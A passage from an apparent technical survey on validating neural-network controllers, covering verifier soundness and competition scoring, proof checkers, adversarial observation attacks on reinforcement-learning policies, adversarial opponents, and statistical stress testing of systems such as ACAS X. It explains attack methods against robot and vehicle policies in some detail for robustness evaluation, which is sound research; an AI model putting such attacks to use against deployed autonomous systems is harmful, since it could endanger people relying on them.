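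*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to construct counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that precision and the order of operations remain a problem for deployed networks. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so a proof that holds on one machine may fail on another. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. That protects the calculation of the bounds, but a tester still has to consider rounding in the deployed system.

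VNN-COMP has tightened its rules in response. In earlier years, a counterexample's input could fall outside the allowed region by a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for a counterexample to a property that another tool had correctly proved. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly. If the output missed the required value by less than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the result against tools that claimed a proof.

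The organisers also include cases with known answers. For one benchmark, they turned 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. α,β-CROWN got all 100 right. Over the whole main track, it received one penalty, on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, while NeuralSAT received 94. Penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new entry, received 955, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

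Most other cases have no known answer, so a false proof can earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have better methods for transformers, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark can't reliably expose unsound tools, because its creators removed nearly all the cases with adversarial examples. Scores are relative to the best tool, so ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5 out of 100.

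SobolBox samples inputs without reading the weights, searches around the most extreme outputs and returns "proved" if the outputs stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Even so, the competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a proof needs its own checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes verifiers that record a tree of every split they made, with evidence for each branch, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. Suppose someone claims that y can reach 1.1 in the absolute-value network. The evidence against this is the pair of lines from the beginning, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The checker only has to add them to get y ≤ 1, which contradicts the claim.

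*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does such calculations with exact fractions, so the checker rejects any proof that a rounding error in the verifier has made invalid. *TorchLean* (2026) checks CROWN-style bounds in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It runs and verifies the network from the same description, so an export error can't make the verified network differ from the one that runs.

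Such checkers are still optional. VNN-COMP requires tools to supply a counterexample when they report a failure, but it accepts a "proved" result without evidence. Its organisers list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

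## advrl: attacking what a reinforcement-learning policy observes

A tester can attack a policy during an episode by altering what it observes, even when a verifier can't prove how the policy will behave over the whole episode. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduced advrl, an open-source PyTorch library with six such attacks.

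### Policies treated as classifiers

As with ART, a tester can run PGD on a policy by treating its chosen action as the class label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) to agents trained with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered the agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

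They played whole games, so they could measure the loss in score. Counting changed actions on saved observations can be misleading. Suppose an attack changes 20 of one car's 200 actions, all on an empty road, and one of another car's 200, at a junction where a lorry is crossing. The first car has the higher rate of changed actions, 10% against 0.5%, but only the second crashes.

Small error rates also add up over an episode. A policy that acts correctly with probability 0.999 at each step has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of completing 200 independent steps without an error, and about a 37% chance of completing 1,000. Real steps aren't independent, because one error can take the agent into situations it never encountered in training. Many errors are also harmless.

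*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that altered only a quarter of the observations, at well-chosen moments, and cut the reward as much as altering all of them.

### The state-adversarial setting

Zhang and colleagues' formal version, the state-adversarial setting, separates what is true from what the policy observes. At each step the environment is in a state s. The attacker replaces the observation with ν(s), which must lie within the budget, usually ε in the maximum norm. The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from the true s. A false GPS reading, for example, doesn't move the car. The robustness of a policy is then the lowest expected return that any such attacker can force:

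min over ν of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a car tries to stay in the middle of its lane. At each step it reads its offset from the centre and steers to correct half the reading. The attacker can falsify the reading by up to 1 metre, and the car leaves the road if its true offset exceeds 0.95 metres. If the reading is always 1 metre too far left, the car drifts right from the centre to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and then 0.97 metres, leaving the road on the fifth step. If the error alternates between 1 metre left and 1 metre right, it changes the steering by the same amount at each step, but the car never strays more than half a metre from the centre.

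Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest reward, but the return can't fall by more than 200 times the largest reward in any case. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by at most about 1%.

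A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which the agent looks up the best action in a table. An attacker who shifts the agent's observed position by one square can make it walk into a trap repeatedly. The paper also reports that policies with an LSTM memory can be more robust, probably because earlier observations help to expose a false one.

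### The six attacks

advrl covers continuous control, where the policy outputs forces for a robot's motors instead of choosing from a list.

| Attack | What it optimises | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | Control of the observations |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The change in the current action | Policy gradients |
| Critic attack | The value of the current action, according to the critic from training | Policy gradients and that critic |
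| Robust Sarsa (RS) | The value of the current action, according to a newly trained critic | Policy gradients, and trial runs with rewards |
| SA-RL | The return over the episode | Trial runs with rewards |
| PA-AD | The return over the episode | Policy gradients, and trial runs with rewards |

Random noise is the baseline. advrl offers uniform, Gaussian and fixed noise.

MAD searches for the observation that changes the action most, measured as a squared distance. In the car example, errors to the left and right change the steering equally, so MAD does not favour pushing the car the same way each time. The squared distance's slope is also exactly zero at the undisturbed observation, so the search needs a little random noise to start. Andam and colleagues found that the code for an early defence, which uses the same search in training, multiplies this noise by the step size a second time.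 With a budget of 0.001 and ten steps, the step size is 0.0001 and the noise is 10,000 times too small. Most later research code builds on that code and has the same bug.

The critic attack uses the critic, a second network that many training methods produce to predict future return. The attack works properly if the critic rates each action in each state. The critic in PPO, a widely used training method, rates only states, so the attack searches for an observation that resembles a bad situation. This can help the policy. For example, if the car is half a metre right of centre, the worst-looking reading within the budget is 1.5 metres right, so the car steers back towards the middle.

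RS avoids this by training its own critic. The tester runs the policy, records the rewards, and fits a function Q(s, a) so that the value of each action matches the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. A second term keeps Q smooth so the attack doesn't follow misleading gradients. The attack then searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest Q in the true state.

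SA-RL trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, treating the policy as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. The attacker can learn to push the car the same way every time. It doesn't need the policy's gradients, so SA-RL is a black-box attack. On two simulated robots, RS left the policy with less than a tenth of its usual reward, while SA-RL made the robots run backwards and earn a large negative reward.

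An SA-RL attacker has to choose a change for every number in the observation. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the observation has 111 numbers, while the action has only eight, one for each motor. PA-AD therefore trains a network to choose the most harmful action, then uses FGSM to find a perturbation that pushes the policy towards that action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-AD, reports that it beats SA-RL in most cases, and by a wide margin on Ant.

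Zhang and colleagues tested the first four attacks on ordinary PPO policies for three simulated robots. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

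RS removed 80% of the return on Walker2d, but a tester who tried only the first three attacks would have judged the policy almost perfectly robust. On Humanoid, noise and the critic attack seemed to raise the return, but this may be chance because the undisturbed returns varied so much between episodes.

### Results on defended policies

Andam and colleagues used advrl to test PPO policies from six defensive training methods. The table shows four of them:

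- SA-Reg penalises changes in the action when the observation changes slightly.
- PA-ATLA trains the policy alternately with a PA-AD attacker.
- WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return.
- Advis, their own method, calculates bounds on the policy's actions with auto_LiRPA, then reweights recorded episodes to estimate the return under attack.

Each attack ran with many different settings, and the table gives the lowest return that any of them produced.

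| Robot and budget | Defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
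| | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | 1,569 | 1,642 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Advis has the highest worst-case reward on all three robots, but without an attack it earns about a quarter less than SA-Reg on Hopper and Walker2d. The WocaR-RL policies earn the most on two robots without an attack, but have the lowest worst-case reward on all three. They may do better as originally published, because Andam and colleagues left out a penalty that earlier work had added to the other methods.

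On Walker2d, a tester who ran only SA-RL would have ranked PA-ATLA far above Advis, while one who ran only RS would have ranked Advis higher. RS, which trains for the fewest steps, was the strongest attack on ten of the 18 combinations of robot and defence, SA-RL on seven and PA-AD on one. With only black-box access, SA-RL still beat PA-AD on 12 of the 18, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. The robots here have at most 17 numbers in their observations, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results on Ant.

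The study has no results for undefended PPO, so it can't show how much return each defence preserved. Without results for MAD or random noise, it also can't show how much more effective the learned attackers were than these simpler attacks.

### How many attackers are enough

A policy may look robust only because the learned attack against it was poorly trained. Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings for PA-AD against each of the six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so settings tuned on one policy are a poor choice for the next.

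They therefore used 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Each SA-RL or PA-AD attacker trained for two million steps, as many as the policy itself, for a total of nearly 3.8 billion simulated steps per policy. Testing the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or over five days on 64 cores. Random search over up to 56 settings came close to the strongest RS attacks but never beat the full grid, so it is a reasonable substitute when computing power is limited. None of this testing is practical on a physical robot.

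The way scores are averaged can also change which policy looks more robust. Suppose policy A earns 3,000 against 98 attackers and nothing against two, while policy B earns 2,500 against all 100. A has the higher mean, 2,940, but the lower minimum. Andam and colleagues recommend conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. Over the worst 5%, A scores 1,800 and B scores 2,500. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when the average covers the worst 2% of attackers or less, and SA-Reg does better when it covers more.

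The score reported for each attacker is the interquartile mean of the returns from 1,000 episodes, which discards the lowest and highest quarters. If an attack makes a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes and has no effect on the rest, that score hardly changes. advrl saves the return of every episode, so a tester who cares about rare falls can calculate a different average.

### What access is worth

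*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks with different levels of access to the same policies. The white-box attack was FGSM, the transfer attack used a substitute policy, and the query attack estimated gradients from output scores. The paper reports returns over the first 500 frames.

| Task and budget | No attack | White-box | Transfer | Queries |
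|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS driving, 0.05 | 571 | 6 | 45 | 12 |
| Pong, 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 |
| Enduro racing, 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 |

The black-box attacks did nearly as much damage as the white-box attacks in most rows. But one-step FGSM is a weak use of white-box access, and the attacker in the transfer setting could train the substitute in the same environment with the same algorithm. Using the same algorithm may matter less, since the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which attacks made for one training algorithm also worked on others.

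The query attack needs 14,112 queries for each 84×84 frame. At ten milliseconds a query, 500 frames would take almost 20 hours, far too slow for a moving car. Pan and colleagues therefore calculated a single perturbation from a few early frames and added it to all later ones. In TORCS, with a budget of 0.05, they used 12 of the first 60 frames. The return fell to 30 when they chose the frames where the predicted action values differed most, but only to 303 when they chose the frames where those values differed least.

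Zhao and colleagues assumed even less access. They only recorded an agent playing 500 episodes, then trained a model to predict its actions from its observations and previous actions. The model predicted the next action correctly 86% to 97% of the time in three games, and the next ten actions 82% to 97% of the time. They then attacked the model with FGSM and PGD and transferred the perturbations to the agent.

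These perturbations changed the agent's action more often than random noise of the same size, but lowered its score about as much as the noise did. Counting only changed actions would have made the attack look much better than noise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tests of attacks on agents should include random noise as a baseline. Their attack also got weaker as an episode went on, probably because the disturbed agent reached situations missing from the recordings. It was more useful for changing one particular action after a chosen delay.

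### Opponents that attack by acting

An attacker who can't alter the observations directly may still influence them by acting in the same environment as the policy. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents against fixed victims in simulated contests, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victims. In one contest, the victim had to run past the opponent to a finishing line. The trained opponent never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, while a normal opponent won 47%. Its odd movements produced observations unlike those the victim had learned from. The perturbation budget doesn't apply because the observations are genuine.

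That was a black-box attack. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested whether an opponent does better if it can also see the victim's internal state. They trained opponents against 20 victims in a football simulator, for 50 million steps each. One group saw only the pitch. A second also saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, a third saw the pitch and the activations of the victim's last hidden layer, and a fourth saw all of these.

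All three white-box groups beat the black-box group, with p-values of 0.006 or less. The two with access to the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box group did after 50 million. Developers already have this access, so they can run the attack with far fewer steps.

Part of the gain may come simply from the white-box opponents seeing the victim's next action before choosing their own. The last hidden layer also reveals this action, since the victim calculates its action from that layer. The experiment can't separate this advantage from that of understanding the victim's weaknesses.

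White-box access helped less elsewhere. In an attack on the small language model GPT-2, it sped up the adversary's training, but the black-box version had caught up by the end. That "black-box" version was restricted only in what it could observe of the model, and could still alter the model's internal activations. When Casper and colleagues trained a simulated robot against such adversaries to make it more robust, giving the adversaries white-box access brought no clear benefit.

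### Other toolkits

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduced a library that is easier to connect to existing agents because it works with the common packages Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium. The library perturbs observations with FGSM, PGD or JSMA (which changes only the most influential inputs) and can apply seven defences, such as averaging the last three observations. It does not yet support black-box attacks, though they are planned.

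Its results need careful interpretation. On a lunar-landing task, FGSM cut a DQN agent's performance, averaged over several budgets, to 79% of normal, and PGD only to 85%. PGD should be the stronger attack, but RoAd-RL's default is ten steps of ε/10 each, so PGD uses the full budget on an input only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A PPO agent on a motorway task scored exactly 100% under every attack and every defence. The paper treats this task as largely robust, but the constant score suggests that the agent ignores its observations or that the disturbance never reached it.

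RoAd-RL also calculates each perturbation on the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards. An attacker who knew about the averaging could allow for it, so these tests probably overstate how well the defences work. Even so, several defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging raised a landing agent's performance under PGD from 59% to 75%, but it cut the performance of a motorway agent, which PGD had barely affected, from 100% to 53%.

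Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, disturbs rewards, actions and the environment as well as observations. AdaStress searches a simulator for rare failures.

RLAB, described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), uses a reinforcement-learning agent to attack image classifiers, whereas advrl attacks reinforcement-learning policies. At each step, RLAB's agent adds distortion to sensitive parts of the image and removes it where it has little effect. Sarkar and colleagues report that it needs fewer queries than earlier attacks. Because the model under test is a classifier that sees one image at a time, RLAB can't measure how much return a policy would lose.

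## AdaStress and learned Markov models: finding policy failures without reading the weights

A policy can fail without an attacker. An unlucky run of gusts can push a drone off course even if all its observations are correct, so attacks on observations, like those in advrl, won't reveal the problem. The obvious test is to run the policy in a simulator that randomly draws the wind, the sensor noise and the behaviour of other traffic. This doesn't require access to the weights, but it takes a great many runs.

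If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a failure rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs, or five weeks at ten seconds a run. If one of the runs fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total. Higher confidence takes more runs. A validation in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) allows a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong conclusion, which takes at least 145,087 runs. That number is ln(2,000,000)/0.0001, with a factor of two because the validation checks two conditions.

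Even 300,000 successful runs don't show an engineer what a failure would look like.

### Rewarding an agent for causing likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, AST, for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. AST trains a second agent to choose the disturbances, much as SA-RL trains its attacker. But instead of setting a perturbation budget, it penalizes unlikely disturbances, because almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment.

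| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is how far the run stayed from failing |
| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s), the log-likelihood of disturbance x in state s |

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the agent gets the highest reward by causing a failure through the most likely sequence it can find. The distance d distinguishes near misses from uneventful runs, which makes the search much faster.

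*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) shows how the reward works with the example of a small aircraft approaching a runway in ten steps. At each step a gust moves the aircraft sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, and it fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the centre line. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, one gust of 1 would be enough, but it lowers the log-likelihood by 1²/(2 × 0.03²), or 556, compared with calm air. Ten gusts of 0.1 in the same direction lower it by only 56, so the agent learns to apply a small gust in the same direction at every step.

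Up to a constant shared by every path, a calm landing earns −1 and the steady gusts earn R_E − 56. If the bonus R_E is below about 55, the agent earns the most by not disturbing the aircraft, and the tester sees no failures.

AdaStress is NASA's open-source implementation of adaptive stress testing, written in Julia. The user supplies a simulator with random variables of known distribution, a test for failure and preferably a distance to failure. The documentation describes two ways to connect the package to the simulator. Through the grey-box interface, the agent searching for failures sets random variables such as wind or sensor noise directly. Through the black-box interface, it can set only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. Neither interface requires the policy's weights. Many policies run in Python simulators, which need a bridge to Julia. NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress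 integration* notebook builds one, but includes a warning that the notebook may not run correctly.

### One search, step by step

Setting seeds is enough because a simulator given the same seed always draws the same "random" numbers, so each seed corresponds to one particular disturbance, even though the agent can't observe which. The search can also return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

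Lee and colleagues search over seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs also use. Each pass has four steps:

1. Restart the simulator and follow seeds already in the tree, choosing one at each state.
2. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. From there, draw seeds at random until the run ends.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average for each seed followed on the way.

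In the first step, the search has to decide between trying a new seed and repeating an old one. With Lee and colleagues' settings, it tries a new seed if it has so far used fewer than 0.5 × N⁰·⁸⁵ at that state, where N is the number of visits. After 20 visits the limit is 6.4, so a search that has already tried seven seeds picks one of those again. It picks the one with the highest value of

Q + 100 × √(ln N / n),

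where Q is the seed's average total reward and n is how often the search has tried it. Suppose seed A has an average of −60 over six tries and seed B scored −140 on its only try. Their values are about 11 and 33, so the search gives B another chance. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks and the averages matter more.

The search keeps the best sequence of seeds it has seen, and an engineer can replay that sequence to watch the failure again.

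### Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The ACAS Xu networks in the verification competition belong to the same family. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs with hidden internal state, so the test was black-box. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, drawn from a statistical model of radar data, and a failure meant that two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

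With two aircraft, they ran 2,000 passes from each of 100 starting positions and found a near-collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they ran 1,000 passes from each position and found a near-collision from 25 of the 100. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time on the same laptop.

In one failure, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond. The pilot told to climb then did so from below the other aircraft, and a later instruction to reverse came too late. In other failures, a pilot first flew hard against the instruction, or suddenly dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues consider these very unlikely in practice.

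The most useful finding was a fault in how ACAS X handles three-aircraft encounters. It coordinates aircraft in pairs, and all three could receive conflicting messages. The system then told all of them to hold the same vertical rate, so they closed in without gaining separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, so it is good evidence that AST finds real design flaws, but not that it finds ones the developers would have missed. In the slides *AI Verification Tools*, Agogino says AdaStress found previously unknown failures in the version of ACAS X for small drones, but the slides don't describe them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested that version with PPO instead of the tree search and report significantly better performance.

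AST can also compare two systems by running both on the same seeds and rewarding the agent when only one fails. Searches from 2,700 starting positions found 28 paths, from 10 of those positions, on which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. They also found 39 paths, from 22 positions, on which only TCAS failed. Designers can learn from these paths how the systems differ. For example, ACAS X sometimes warns later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing fast.

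ACAS X isn't a neural network, but the same method applies to one. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied it to a learned policy that keeps aircraft apart.

### From a failure to a failure rate

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search could steer the aircraft into a near-collision. In ordinary random simulation, a later version of ACAS X had one near-collision in about 5,700 encounters. The search found no near-collision from the other 82 starting positions, but Lee and colleagues point out that one may be impossible or the search may have missed it.

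AST also gives each failure a likelihood, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft swapped altitudes. This likelihood is a probability density, so its size depends on the units, and a tiny value doesn't mean the risk is low. If the landing example measured gusts in centimetres instead of metres, the density of a ten-step path would fall by a factor of 10²⁰, although the aircraft would be no safer. The density also describes one exact path and leaves out similar paths that end in the same failure. Lipkis and Agogino, who develop AdaStress, say that AST can't produce valid failure probabilities by itself.

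Their correction is importance sampling, which draws disturbances near the failures that AST found and weights each one to offset the biased choice. Suppose a single gust has a standard deviation of 1 and causes a failure if it exceeds 4, as about three gusts in 100,000 do. A tester can instead draw gusts centred on 4, so that half of them fail, and multiply each failure by the ratio of the gust's likelihood under the true distribution to its likelihood under the shifted one. A gust of exactly 4 then counts as 0.00034 of a failure and a gust of 5 as 0.000006. The average over all draws, including those that don't fail, is again about three in 100,000, but a few thousand draws are enough to estimate it well.

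Lipkis and Agogino tested this on the landing example, where they could calculate the true failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would produce about one failure in 2.5 trillion runs. They trained an agent for 25,000 runs, then sampled 10 million more near the failures it had learned to cause. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 6.0 × 10⁻¹³. That is impressive for so rare an event, but the aircraft doesn't steer at all, so the example tests the arithmetic more than the method's value for a real controller.

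The errors also tend to make the system look safer than it is. If the agent has learned only some of the ways to fail, the estimate leaves out the rest and is too low. The errors grow over long runs because small mismatches at each step multiply. Lipkis and Agogino suggest also running ordinary random simulations to get an independent upper bound, for which the 3/n rule applies again.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a search for critical regions to certify failure probabilities for whole sets of starting states.

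### Building a Markov chain from recorded runs

As part of EnnCore, a British research project on neural network safety, a group at the University of Liverpool estimates the probabilities of different outcomes without searching for failures. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) studied a small wheeled robot that uses a laser scanner to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They recorded 300 runs, summarised them as a Markov chain, and used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely various outcomes are in that chain.

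The chain has five states: negligible risk, three rising levels of risk, and a crash. The distance to the nearest obstacle determines the risk level. For example, more than 3 metres might count as negligible and 2 to 3 metres as the first level. The probability of moving from state i to state j is the share of recorded steps from i that went to j. A second, two-state chain ends the mission with probability 1/l at each step, where l is the average length of the recorded missions.

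A chain with three states is enough to show the calculation. Suppose 120 recorded runs average 100 steps each. Of 10,000 steps that began far from obstacles, 1,000 brought the robot near one. Of 2,000 steps that began near an obstacle, 998 took it away again, 1,000 left it near and 2 ended in a crash. Write F and N for the probability of an eventual crash from far and from near. The mission continues after each step with probability 0.99, so

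F = 0.99 × (0.9F + 0.1N)

N = 0.001 + 0.99 × (0.499F + 0.5N).

The solution is F = 1.6%, close to the rate of 2 crashes in 120 runs. A model checker solves such equations for much larger chains and can calculate quantities that a count of crashes can't provide.

| Property | What the model checker calculates |
|---|---|
| Safety | The probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Robustness | The probability of still completing the mission after reaching the highest risk level |
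| Resilience | How little a successful mission strays into the risky levels, relative to the worst case |
| Detection | How soon the robot reaches the highest risk level, relative to the length of a successful mission |

Dong and colleagues also defined a fifth property, recovery, but existing model checkers couldn't calculate it.

Training made resilience and detection more stable but didn't improve them, probably because the training reward doesn't include either. Early in training, the robot was safe mainly because it moved cautiously and never reached its goal. As sensor noise increased, safety and robustness fell, while resilience and detection rose.

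Those rises reflect worse performance. Detection goes up when the robot gets into trouble sooner. Resilience is averaged only over missions without a crash, so it rises when noise turns the worst missions into crashes.

### What 300 runs can support

PRISM's answer is exact for the chain it receives, but the chain is an estimate. In the three-state example, two crashes in 2,000 steps are compatible with a true crash rate from 0.012% to 0.36% per step. PRISM calculates a 1.6% crash probability for a mission, but this range of rates gives probabilities from 0.2% to 5.6%.

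If the recordings contain no crashes, the chain gives a crash probability of exactly zero. But by the 3/n rule, 2,000 steps near obstacles without a crash support only an upper bound of 0.15% per step, or 2.4% per mission. Counting whole runs gives almost the same bound, 3/120 or 2.5%. Building a chain therefore adds no evidence about crashes beyond what the runs contain, and 300 runs without a crash can't support a crash probability below about 1%.

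Dong and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals, although they cite a method for doing so. They chose 300 runs because the results changed little between 300 and 500. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in any of the 500, and the results would look just as stable.

The chain also ignores history, so a robot half a metre from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. The chain's average over these two cases may be right for the recorded missions but wrong for a new building with more dead ends. The chain also simplifies mission length. If missions average 100 steps, almost 10% of the chain's missions end within ten, which may be too soon for any real robot to reach its goal.

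Two other tools do not estimate a Markov chain. COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) checks the policy within a complete probabilistic model of the environment that the user supplies. This avoids sampling error, but someone has to write the model. *ROVER* (2025) checks recorded runs against rules about timing and measures the margin by which each run meets them, which gives more information about those runs than a risk level does.

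### The white-box alternative

The same group also has a method that reads the policy's weights. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests an underwater vehicle that learned to dock in a cage. Because sensors never give the vehicle's exact position, the method starts from a small box of possible positions and, like NNV and CORA, bounds the region the vehicle could reach at each step. If this region never touches the cage walls, every path from that box is safe.

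They then repeat this for many boxes and weight each by how often missions start there. If boxes covering 80% of missions prove safe, the estimated failure probability is 20%. The estimate is pessimistic because the region can touch a wall that no actual path would hit. Over 500 starting positions, the method gave a more cautious result than random simulation. With POLAR, the existing tool they built on, errors grew so fast that almost every box looked unsafe. Their improved version gave tighter regions and cut the average calculation time from 129 seconds to 7.

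The chain can miss a rare crash between recorded runs, whereas the reachability method covers every point in a box but can label a safe box unsafe. The reachability method's overall figure is still a statistical estimate because it rests on a sample of 500 boxes. Even if all of them had been safe, the 3/n rule would show only that the unsafe share is probably below 0.6%. The method also needs the vehicle's physics as equations, while the chain needs only recordings. Slides from the project (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2022, in *EnnCore*) list learning accurate chains from fewer samples, scalability and unknown environments as open problems.

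### Errors in the simulator

Every figure so far also depends on the simulator, and errors in it can matter far more than sampling error. The landing example treats each gust as independent. If the wind instead blows steadily throughout the approach, with the same standard deviation at each step, the failure probability rises from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.16%, about four billion times higher. Importance sampling on the original simulator would not reveal this. AST would still find the steady push, but would score it as ten independent, unlikely gusts rather than one steady wind.

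In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, which probably hid some failures. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make real pilots more careful, so it made some failures look more likely than they are. Testing on real hardware only partly solves such problems. To avoid crashing their underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues sensibly ran it only from starting points they had already verified as safe. Those runs could reveal starting points wrongly marked safe, but not those wrongly marked unsafe.

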